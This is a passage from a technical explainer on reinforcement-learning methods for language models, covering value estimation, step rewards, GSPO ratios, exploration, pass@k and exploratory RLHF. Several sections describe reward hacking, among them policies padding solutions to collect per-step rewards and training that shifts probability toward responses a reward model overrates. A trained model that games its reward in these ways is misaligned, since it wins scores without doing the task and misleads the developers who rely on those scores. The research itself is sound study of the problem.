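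However, the network looked well trained by a standard measure, as its predictions explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in the rewards. The two results could both hold if the network mostly learned which problems were easy, because that would explain much of the variance without identifying which step in a solution mattered.

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that a value network can learn little more than the average reward of the responses to each problem, which is the baseline that GRPO uses for every token. They froze a policy, trained a value network on its responses to about 1,000 mathematics problems, and tested the network on about 5,000 prefixes. Its predictions were nearly identical to the group average. On prefixes the network had not seen, its average error was 0.161, against 0.164 for the group average. After it trained on those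 prefixes, its error fell to 0.152. With a value network in this state, PPO provides almost no real token-level credit, despite the memory needed for a second large network.

### Values from responses already sampled

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to estimate values without a value network or extra continuations. Both look for points where different responses to the same prompt have reached a similar stage, and combine the final rewards of those responses.

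The first method, Numca, uses the numbers in a solution as milestones. If several responses have produced the same set of numbers so far, their average reward becomes the value of reaching that stage. The second, Hista, compares the network's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. It finds the prefixes closest to the one in question and weights their final rewards by the inverse of their distance:

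$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i\, r_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1}{\text{distance}(s_t, s_i)}$$

Suppose the three nearest prefixes are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and their responses received rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the estimate is 0.57, compared with 0.33 for a plain average. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting has no more bias than the group average if prefixes with similar hidden states tend to receive the same reward. They acknowledge that their assumptions do not suit open-ended programming.

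The comparison used prefixes from a 3B Qwen model. The table shows each method's average absolute error in estimating the chance of success. The value network's figures are for prefixes it had trained on.

| Estimate | General mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| Value network | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
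| Hista | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| One fresh continuation | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.162 |
| Two fresh continuations | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.113 |
| Three fresh continuations | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.083 |

Hista is about as accurate as an estimate from two fresh continuations. Numca's advantage appears mainly on problems chosen for having many intermediate numbers, where its error was 0.132, compared with 0.175 for the group average. This test estimated each correct value from only 20 continuations, which gives a standard error of 0.11 when the true value is 0.5, so even a perfect method would have had a measured error above zero.

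Better value estimates led to only modest gains in training. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and trained nine base models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose by between 0.5 and 2.3 points for eight of the models and fell by 0.4 for the other. A 1.5B model that already wrote long chains of reasoning gained 1.1 points. Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. For instance, the 7B model gained half a point overall but lost 2.8 points on MATH. Chen and colleagues attribute the one overall loss partly to the randomness of reinforcement learning, which could also explain some of the smaller gains. The pattern across models still suggests a real benefit, though a much smaller one than one might expect from the improvement in value estimates.

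### Rewards for individual steps

VinePPO and Hista divide up a reward that arrives at the end. Another approach rewards each step directly, usually with a process reward model, a network that scores the intermediate steps of a solution. In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) list the practical drawbacks of these models: people cannot label enough steps by hand, automatic labels are often unreliable, and the extra network uses memory that could hold larger batches.

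Step rewards also give the policy new errors to exploit. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 points to any step that looks sound. A solution with five such steps receives 4.5 points, while one that spreads the same argument over twenty steps would receive 18. The policy can raise its total reward by padding, even if every step is correct.

Rewarding each step by the change in estimated success avoids this problem. A step that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a reward of 0.2, and a step that leaves it unchanged gets zero. With the usual final reward still in place, this is the reward shaping described earlier, so bad estimates cannot change which response is best, though they can still slow or misdirect learning.

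An experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows how much the timing of rewards can matter to PPO. They trained Llama-3-8B with token rewards from a DPO model, then moved those rewards to the end of each sentence or of the whole response without changing their total. In another version, they subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards at the last token, so the total was just the ordinary reward model's score. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks judged by a language model, adjusted for the judge's preference for long or elaborate answers.

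| When the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| At each token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| At the end of the response | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| At each token, with the DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

Giving rewards earlier in the response clearly helped, and the last row shows that the benefit did not depend on the DPO model's overall score for a response. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the token rewards work mainly as reward shaping. They also report that their method matched ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data.

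But all these versions use PPO with λ = 0.95, so a reward at the end of a long response reaches the early tokens almost entirely through an unreliable value network. Moving rewards earlier may therefore fix a weakness of PPO that RLOO does not have, since RLOO gives the full advantage to every token. The benchmark comparison included ordinary PPO and several methods related to DPO, but neither RLOO nor GRPO.

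Wu and colleagues try to obtain step rewards from the policy itself. Their method, SPRO, adds a second term to GRPO's advantage for token $t$ of response $i$:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \tilde{R}_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}_j\big(\tilde{R}_{j,t}\big), \qquad \tilde{R}_{i,t} = \beta \sum_{k \le t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k})}$$

The average covers the responses in the group that have a token at position $t$. Wu and colleagues justify the log ratios with the result that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. They report 12.9 per cent higher test accuracy than GRPO, and the same performance as GRPO in 29 per cent of the computing time. They also report a 7.2 per cent gain over PRIME, which trains a separate network to supply token rewards.

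The theory supports these results less than the paper suggests. The reward for which the current policy is optimal may be unrelated to correct answers. The log ratios of earlier tokens depend only on the prefix, so on average they act roughly as a baseline. The remaining part, the current token's log ratio, has the opposite sign to the KL penalty, so the added term tends to push the policy further in whatever direction it has already moved. Information about correctness still comes only from the final reward.

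Wu and colleagues also say that SPRO prevents reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. They cite shorter responses and output that stayed varied, but neither is strong evidence, because a policy can exploit an error in many different ways and in responses of any length.

### Token ratios and response ratios

The choice between tokens and whole responses comes up again in off-policy correction. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, developed GSPO, which replaces GRPO's token ratios with their geometric mean. With $\rho_{i,t}$ for the token ratios and $T_i$ for the length of the response, the formula is

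$$s_i = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

Suppose a response has four tokens, and the second has become twice as likely since sampling while the others are unchanged. The possible corrections multiply the tokens' gradients as follows:

| Correction | Multipliers for the four tokens |
|---|---|
| Each token's ratio, as in GRPO | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| The product over the response | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
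| The geometric mean, as in GSPO | 1.19, 1.19, 1.19, 1.19 |
| The product up to the current token | 1, 2, 2, 2 |

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a trade-off between bias and noise. Token ratios are biased because they ignore how the probability of the preceding text has changed. Their full product is unbiased but noisy, and their geometric mean is less noisy but no longer an exact correction. The paper recommends the cumulative ratio in the last row, which it presents as unbiased and less noisy than the full product. This ratio gives the exact policy gradient only if the advantage is also correct for the current policy, but a final score reflects how the older policy finished the response.

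GSPO thus matches the unit of reward without giving the bandit's exact correction. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the ratio for the whole response "theoretically well-founded", but this describes the full product, before GSPO takes its root. GSPO's gradient also contains a factor of $1/T_i$, as the formula in *HISPO* (2026) makes clear:

$$s_i\, A_i\, \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

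Dr. GRPO removes this division by length. On the first gradient step after sampling, all the ratios are 1, and the policy-gradient parts of GSPO and GRPO are identical.

That identity also weakens a common objection to GSPO. *HISPO* criticises it for treating an entire chain of reasoning as one unit, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that a shared ratio obscures token-level credit. But an importance ratio measures how far a token's probability has moved since sampling, not whether the token helped. GRPO's separate ratios do not identify good tokens either, because every token in a response has the same advantage.

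Clipping is a better-founded concern. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a positive advantage, GRPO would stop updating the second token in the example, while GSPO would keep updating all four. If one token in a 1,000-token response doubled in probability and the rest stayed the same, the geometric mean of the probability ratios would rise only to 1.0007. GSPO therefore needs a much narrower range for clipping to have any effect. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* warns that the narrow range GSPO often uses may restrict updates too much and slow learning.

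Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO trains more efficiently than GRPO and makes the training of mixture-of-experts models more stable. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a succession of long tasks, uses GSPO throughout because token ratios can accumulate into unstable gradients. It remains unclear which part of GSPO produces these benefits. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with GSPO's clipping, once with the importance ratio as a multiplier and once without it. The learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls this a preliminary validation of the idea that the benefits come from clipping whole responses, which is as much as a test of one model on one dataset can support.

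### When finer credit is worth its cost

Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and only one of the ten steps in its response decides the result. With a single baseline of 0.5, every step gets an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5. For the nine steps that made no difference, this advantage is pure noise with a variance of 0.25. The noise averages out over many responses, but it grows with response length because longer responses have more irrelevant steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in real solutions have little or no effect on the chance of success, so finer credit has the most potential to help with long reasoning.

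How much of this noise it removes depends on the accuracy of the value estimates. Perfect estimates would give the nine irrelevant steps an advantage of zero. With nine continuations per prefix, each estimate has a standard error of 0.17 while the outcome is still open, and the difference between two estimates has a variance of 0.056, about four and a half times less than with the single baseline. Once the outcome is settled, all continuations receive the same score and the noise disappears. A value network that predicts the group average for every prefix would remove none of the noise.

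Training on four and a half times as many responses would reduce the noise of the undecided steps by the same amount, while generating far less text than the continuations require. But the program has to compute gradients for every response it trains on, and not for the continuations. The better choice depends on whether generation or gradient computation is the bottleneck, and on how many responses per prompt the developers have the compute to train on. For short responses that take little compute to generate, a group average such as RLOO's is hard to improve on.

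The choice is harder for agents that use tools. Their episodes are long and take a lot of computation, especially in large groups, so careful credit would be especially useful. But restarting an episode from the middle means restoring the files, web pages and programs that the agent has changed, as well as its text. Chen and colleagues suggest Hista for these tasks because it needs no restarts, though they tested it only on single responses.

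## Does sampling from the current model explore enough?

Even fine-grained credit assignment only works on responses that the policy has sampled. Most bandit algorithms include a rule for trying actions that the learner knows little about. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO have no such rule, so they mostly sample responses that are already likely under the current policy.

### Uncertain actions and unlikely ones

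Suppose an advertiser has shown advertisement A 1,000 times and received 60 clicks, and advertisement B 20 times and received one. A's observed click rate is higher, at 6 per cent against 5, but the estimate for B is much less certain. An upper confidence bound algorithm ranks each option by an optimistic estimate, such as the observed rate plus two standard errors. This is 7.5 per cent for A and 14.7 per cent for B, so the algorithm shows B. If B turns out to be poor, its bound falls and the algorithm returns to A. Thompson sampling randomly draws a click rate for each advertisement from the rates that are plausible given the data, and shows the advertisement with the higher draw. If every click rate was equally plausible beforehand, it would show B about 63 per cent of the time. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and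 Xie, 2026) lists both among the standard strategies for balancing exploration and exploitation.

Both methods need an estimate of uncertainty, and the usual policy-gradient methods don't keep one. If the model rarely writes a response, training treats it the same way whether it is known to be bad or has never been tried. In the inner loop, where a fixed reward model scores the responses, scoring the same response twice also gains nothing. The difficulty is finding good responses among far more candidates than anyone could score.

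In the earlier three-response example, the expected gradient for each logit was the response's probability times its advantage, $\pi_i(r_i - J)$. The expected gradient for a response with probability 0.001 is therefore a hundredth of that for an equally good response with probability 0.1. If a prompt has one good response, which scores 1, and one bad response, which scores 0, exact gradient ascent with step size 1 takes four steps to raise the good response's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, but about 250 to raise it from 0.001 to 0.002.

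Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so a rare response usually contributes nothing to the estimate and occasionally contributes a lot. A response with probability 0.001 appears in 0.8 per cent of groups of 8 samples and 6.2 per cent of groups of 64. The program would need 693 samples for an even chance of drawing it at least once. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to a rare success, but only after the program has sampled it.

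This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because a neural network doesn't store a separate logit for each response. Rewarding a response to one prompt also changes the probabilities of responses to other prompts. How much this helps is the main uncertainty in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new.

### Why responses become less varied

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

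$$H(\pi) = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. Training tends to lower entropy because it raises the probability of responses that are both good and common the most, which makes them more common in the next batch. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy that first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up using only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start, although others exist.

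PPO's clipping adds to the problem. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the importance ratio, a token with probability 0.01 stops receiving upward updates in a batch once it reaches 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, describe how this can lead to "entropy collapse", in which the policy becomes almost deterministic. They use a remedy called Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit more than it lowers the lower one, to give limits of 0.78 and 1.28. If a token's probability rose exactly to the limit in every batch, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one. They report that the change improved both exploration and the robustness of training.

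Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, dividing the logits by a number greater than 1 before turning them into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and one has probability 0.01, a temperature of 2 raises that probability to 0.09. But the temperature affects every token, including those to which the model rightly assigned a high probability. A policy that avoids a serious slip at 99.9 per cent of tokens has a 37 per cent chance of writing 1,000 tokens without one. If a higher temperature lowers the per-token rate to 99.5 per cent, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

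Another option is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is a special case of the KL penalty, with a uniform distribution as the reference. An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards random tokens, whereas the ordinary KL penalty pulls it towards text the reference model would write.

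Reweighting the rewards has had a small measured effect. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 1.4 points, and giving correct responses less weight avoided most of that loss.

Zheng and colleagues combine Clip-Higher with more selective sampling. They generate a response, find the tokens where the policy's entropy was highest, and sample several new continuations from each of those points. They then multiply the advantages at each point by $\exp(-\Delta V)$, where $\Delta V$ is the change in the estimated chance of success since the previous point. If the chance rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the factor is 0.61, so the update is weaker where the chance has risen. They report that entropy remained stable or gradually rose, and that more groups contained only correct responses. The increase in correct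 groups is weak evidence of exploration, because any method that improved accuracy would also produce it.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

A common measure of what a model can do with many attempts is pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ samples. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is $p$, the chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls, as in this example with two problems:

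| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.01 | 25.5% | 100% |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 45.0% | 54.9% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that real training often works this way. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), they claim that verifiable rewards often improve success with few samples without extending what the model can solve with many. On this view, training sharpens the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) by making its existing solutions more likely. Others reported in 2025 that prolonged training did make previously unreachable problems solvable.

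Cheng and colleagues found that training could either reduce or increase coverage, measured by pass@1024. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. The most common result was a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@1024 than the base model's, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent. On CodeContests, adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in coverage.

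They also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, using 16 responses to each question from each model. A language model sorted the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a loss of variety in methods rather than wording. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model used 5 per cent of the time would be absent from 44 per cent of 16-response samples.

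Their theory explains how coverage could rise or fall without any new strategies. In the limit as the KL penalty goes to zero, the trained policy keeps only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, in the same proportions as in the base model. The model becomes more likely to solve a problem if a rare but valid strategy is among those kept, and can no longer solve it if no valid strategy is. Suppose that training removes every valid strategy for 10 per cent of the problems in a benchmark, and that the base model's chance of success was below 0.36 per cent on no more than 2.5 per cent of the benchmark's problems. The theorem then implies that the base model's pass@1024 is more than 5 percentage points higher than the trained model's. The result assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it doesn't show whether training could create a new one.

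### A case where new strategies appeared

Abdulsalam and colleagues addressed that question with an artificial grammar in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by single rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long string to a target symbol, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target in the right format and 0 otherwise. The problems had five levels of difficulty, and above the first, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens available, so the model needed to use fewer steps.

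Before GRPO training, the model solved 62.5 per cent of the easiest problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. All of its roughly 33,000 attempts at those levels failed, so its average chance of success there was probably below 0.01 per cent. After GRPO, the model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning, which imitates only successful responses, improved faster at first and then levelled off.

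The trained model had learned to combine rules. For instance, it could replace "bae" with "a", skipping the intermediate string "bc". These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. After training, the model could solve problems in 16 attempts that it had rarely solved in 1,024, and the shortcuts it learned also worked with new variables.

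The mix of training problems helps explain how this was possible. Sixty per cent came from the easiest level and none from the two hardest. The model could earn rewards on problems it sometimes solved, learn useful combinations from these problems, and apply them to longer strings. A policy with a separate logit for each response could not have transferred what it learned in this way.

Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but a large share of them were invalid, so GRPO did not do better simply by trying more unusual steps. Suppose that four of eight responses succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the successes and three of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it copies the step. GRPO gives the successful response that contains the step an advantage of 1 and each of the three failures −1, so overall it discourages the step. This explanation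 depends on small groups. As shown earlier, training on correct responses alone has the same average effect if each batch is fresh and used once.

### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* gives a theoretical reason to expect limits to exploration by sampling from the current model. It studies a model in which training changes only the last layer, and assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the sampling policy gives that response a probability of at least $\alpha$, the number of training steps required grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. A policy that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of $k$ would need about $k^N$ steps for a response of $N$ tokens.

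The paper also proves what it calls a base model barrier. In the worst case, any training method that uses only rewards for finished responses needs a number of rewards that grows exponentially with response length to improve much on a base model trained by ordinary gradient descent. Rewards for each step can remove the barrier. If the learner can check after every token whether the response is still correct, the number of checks it needs grows only linearly with response length and at worst linearly with vocabulary size. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the relevant factor falls from about $10^{94}$ to 1 million. In the paper's experiment, responses that started with almost no probability remained very unlikely under final rewards but became more likely under step rewards.

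This theorem describes the worst case, so it does not contradict the grammar experiment, which was an easier case. The grammar offered many routes to a solution, and the model could reuse steps it learned on short problems to solve longer ones. Neither result depends on the base model being strictly unable to produce an answer. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so "new" in this dispute can only mean too rare to find with a realistic number of samples.

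The findings suggest that ordinary training on mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, often while reducing their variety. Training can also make practically unreachable solutions common if it includes easier problems that share their parts. The length of training may also matter, because the combined steps in the grammar experiment appeared only after thousands of iterations. A run that stopped early would have looked like sharpening.

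### What carries over to learned reward models

The link between a response's probability and its gradient doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so training against a reward model also favours responses that are already common, and it should reduce entropy too. One advantage of a reward model for exploration is that its scores come in degrees. Eight wrong answers to a mathematics problem give GRPO no gradient, because they all get the same reward. But a reward model will usually give eight mediocre essays different scores, so training can move towards better ones in small steps.

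The pass@k results transfer less well, because they rely on recognising a correct answer. With a reward model, the equivalent measure is the best score among $k$ responses, and a wider search may find an error in the reward model instead of a better response. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that, in open-ended conversation, picking the best-scoring of several responses from the reference model does about as well as a well-tuned PPO policy. This suggests that the reference model's coverage, the probability it gives to the good responses, is often already adequate for everyday requests.

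### Choosing what to ask people

In the outer loop, which collects human comparisons, the learner does not know the payoffs, so the problem is closer to the one bandit theory addresses. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive collection, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from active collection, in which the learner chooses the prompts and responses to show. Its bounds for passive collection depend on how well the fixed data cover the responses the best policy would give. It also cites a proof that choosing prompts uniformly at random can be so inefficient that the policy stops improving even as comparisons accumulate.

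Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between two responses is more informative when their scores are close, because the result is nearly certain when one score is much higher and is then less sensitive to small differences in score. The bounds of Li and colleagues contain a constant $\kappa = 1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins in the most lopsided pair the model allows. This constant is 4 if all responses are equally good, 22 if the largest gap in score is 3 points, and about 22,000 if the gap is 10.

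### Two rounds of labels

Zhao and colleagues prove that the learner needs no explicit exploration if the reference model has good coverage.

1. Sample $m$ responses from the reference model, collect a human rating for each, and fit a reward model.
2. Compute the best policy for that reward model under the KL penalty.
3. Sample $n$ responses from this intermediate policy and collect ratings for them too.
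4. Refit the reward model on all the ratings and compute the best policy again.

Leaving out constants and a factor for the complexity of the reward model, the following numbers of ratings bring the final policy's objective within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value:

$$m \propto \frac{D^2}{\beta^2}, \qquad n \propto \frac{1}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

The coefficient $D$ measures coverage. It is large if two candidate reward models can agree on almost everything the reference model writes and still disagree widely about some rare response. The first round must collect enough ratings to rule out such disagreements, and it brings the reward model's errors below about β. The intermediate policy is then similar enough to the final one that the second round collects ratings on responses the final policy is likely to write. Poor coverage increases the number of ratings needed in the first round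 only, so this increase doesn't grow with the precision required.

Earlier analyses required a number of ratings proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so reducing the shortfall to a tenth took a hundred times as many ratings. Here it takes only ten times as many once $\varepsilon$ is small. The improvement comes from the KL penalty. As shown earlier, a policy's shortfall from the best one is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which grows with the square of small errors in the scores. Suppose β is 1 and two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model. If the reward model wrongly scores them 0.2 points apart, the shortfall is 0.005. Halving the error to 0.1 points reduces the shortfall to a quarter of that, 0.00125.

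The guarantee assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward function, that the reference model covers the good responses, and that developers can compute the best policy exactly. In practice, they only approximate that policy by training. If people compare pairs of responses instead of rating them, both numbers grow exponentially with the range of possible scores, by a factor of about 150 for a range of 5 and 22,000 for a range of 10.

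### Exploratory preference optimisation

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that sampling from the current policy can explore too little. They consider online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, collects a preference between them, and retrains on all the comparisons so far. Even with only two possible responses, there are reference models for which online DPO has a substantial chance of staying well below the best policy for $\tfrac{1}{2}\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds, or about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01. These reference models give the better response so little probability that online DPO may never sample it, even though it keeps drawing new samples from the current policy.

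Their remedy, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde{y}_i$ from the reference model, and it adds a term to the loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) + L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)$$

The DPO loss fits the policy to the comparisons. The extra term, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the probability of responses that the reference model has already supplied, which leaves more probability for other responses. This is a form of optimism, like an upper confidence bound, because among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the term favours those that imply higher rewards for untried responses. If an untried response is as good as estimated, the policy gains a better response. If it isn't, the next comparison corrects the estimate.

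The number of comparisons that XPO needs grows with $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the coverability. This is the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least $1/C$ of the highest probability that any allowed policy could give it. With two responses, $C$ is at most 2 because an even split gives each one probability $1/2$. This bound holds however poor the reference model is, which is why XPO can succeed where online DPO fails.

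The advantage over online DPO is therefore proven, but only under demanding conditions. Real prompts have far more than two possible responses, and nobody has shown that $C$ is small for a large language model. The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the best policy and that developers can minimise the loss exactly, which the extra term makes harder as β shrinks. As with the two-round algorithm, the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the range of scores. In a preliminary experiment, XPO performed as well as versions of DPO that don't explore deliberately, and it used significantly fewer comparisons.

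*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can also explore inefficiently because of how they choose pairs to compare. It proposes choosing pairs that reduce uncertainty about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Its theory covers a bandit without prompts.

### Exploration with a 9-billion-parameter model

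*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) instead adds an information term to the expected reward when choosing policies, so the learner will accept a somewhat worse response if it would learn more from the feedback.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea at Google DeepMind on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts. Its reward model has 100 additional small output networks with different random starting weights. For each prompt, the program samples 16 responses, and each network predicts the result of every possible comparison. The program then requests a comparison of the pair on which the predictions vary most. If all 100 networks predict even odds, the variance is zero and the program looks for another pair. If half of them give the first response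 a 90 per cent chance of being preferred and the others give it 10 per cent, the comparison is well worth making. When the prompt was to classify the sentiment of a passage, the method passed over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and chose "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a policy trained conventionally on 200,000. Conventional training takes all its comparisons from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million comparisons would match a billion conventional ones. That projection is much less certain than the tenfold gain, because it extends the conventional curve about 5,000 times beyond its data.

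Exploration accounts for only part of even the tenfold gain, because the new system also updates the policy and reward model after every 64 comparisons. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. For responses sampled at random from the current policy, the constant would cancel on average, like a baseline. It may not cancel in their system, which also trains on the best and worst of 16 responses, but they justify the constant by experiment.

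A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements, supplied the comparison labels instead of people and also evaluated the final policies. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, whereas real labellers disagree in less regular ways. The experiment therefore shows that choosing comparisons well can greatly reduce the number needed to learn a complicated but consistent set of preferences.

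It also does little to find rare responses. The program chooses informative pairs from 16 samples of the current policy, and a response with probability 0.001 will appear among them only 1.6 per cent of the time.

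## How training exploits errors in the reward model

In discussions of RLHF, "exploitation" usually means taking advantage of a flaw in the reward model, whereas in bandit problems it means choosing the action that has earned the highest rewards so far. When the reward model's scores contain errors, exploitation in the bandit sense leads to exploitation in the RLHF sense, because a response can score highly by being good or by being overrated, and training reinforces both.

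When a fixed reward model overrates a response, training keeps raising that response's probability, because sampling it more often doesn't reveal the error. By contrast, a gambler who overrates a slot machine after a few lucky wins plays it more and learns how much it really pays.

### How maximisation selects overrated responses

Searching more responses for the highest score tends to find larger errors in the reward model. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the reward model will overrate the highest-scoring of 10 responses by 1.5 points and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2 points.

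Training can also make the policy worse than it was at the start. In the earlier three-response example, let the true worth of A, B and C be 1, 2 and 1. Their scores are still 1, 2 and 4, so the reward model is right about A and B but overrates C by 3 points. The best policies under the KL penalty are then as follows:

| | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected score | Expected true worth | KL divergence |
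|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 2.19 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 3.00 | 1.24 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 3.86 | 1.05 | 1.95 |

The score rises steadily down the table, while true worth rises slightly and then falls below its starting level. True worth is 1 plus the probability of B. As β shrinks, B gains probability as long as its score of 2 is above the policy's average score. The average reaches 2 when β is about 2.7, and after that C's inflated score pushes the average above 2, so B loses probability. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for training that continues after true worth has stopped rising with the score.

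The turning point follows a general rule. Writing $w$ for true worth, and letting β shrink so that $1/\beta$ grows, the best policy's true worth changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, w)$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's own responses. True worth rises while higher-scoring responses tend to be better ones and falls when they tend to be worse. Under the reference model in the example, the correlation between score and true worth is 0.29, so a developer who tested the reward model on those responses would find it somewhat informative. Under the best policy for β = 1, the correlation is −0.45. The reward model is the same in both cases, but the policy now writes C more than half the time.

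*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of error "decision-dependent", because optimisation changes which responses the reward model scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case in which the starting model produces the overrated response only 2 per cent of the time. The score again correlates positively with quality at first, but strong optimisation still shifts probability to that response.

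The size of an error therefore matters less than which responses it favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The paper also cites an analysis of other possible curves, including those where true worth falls immediately or falls and then recovers. In the formula above, true worth falls immediately when the covariance is negative under the reference model.

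### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold standard

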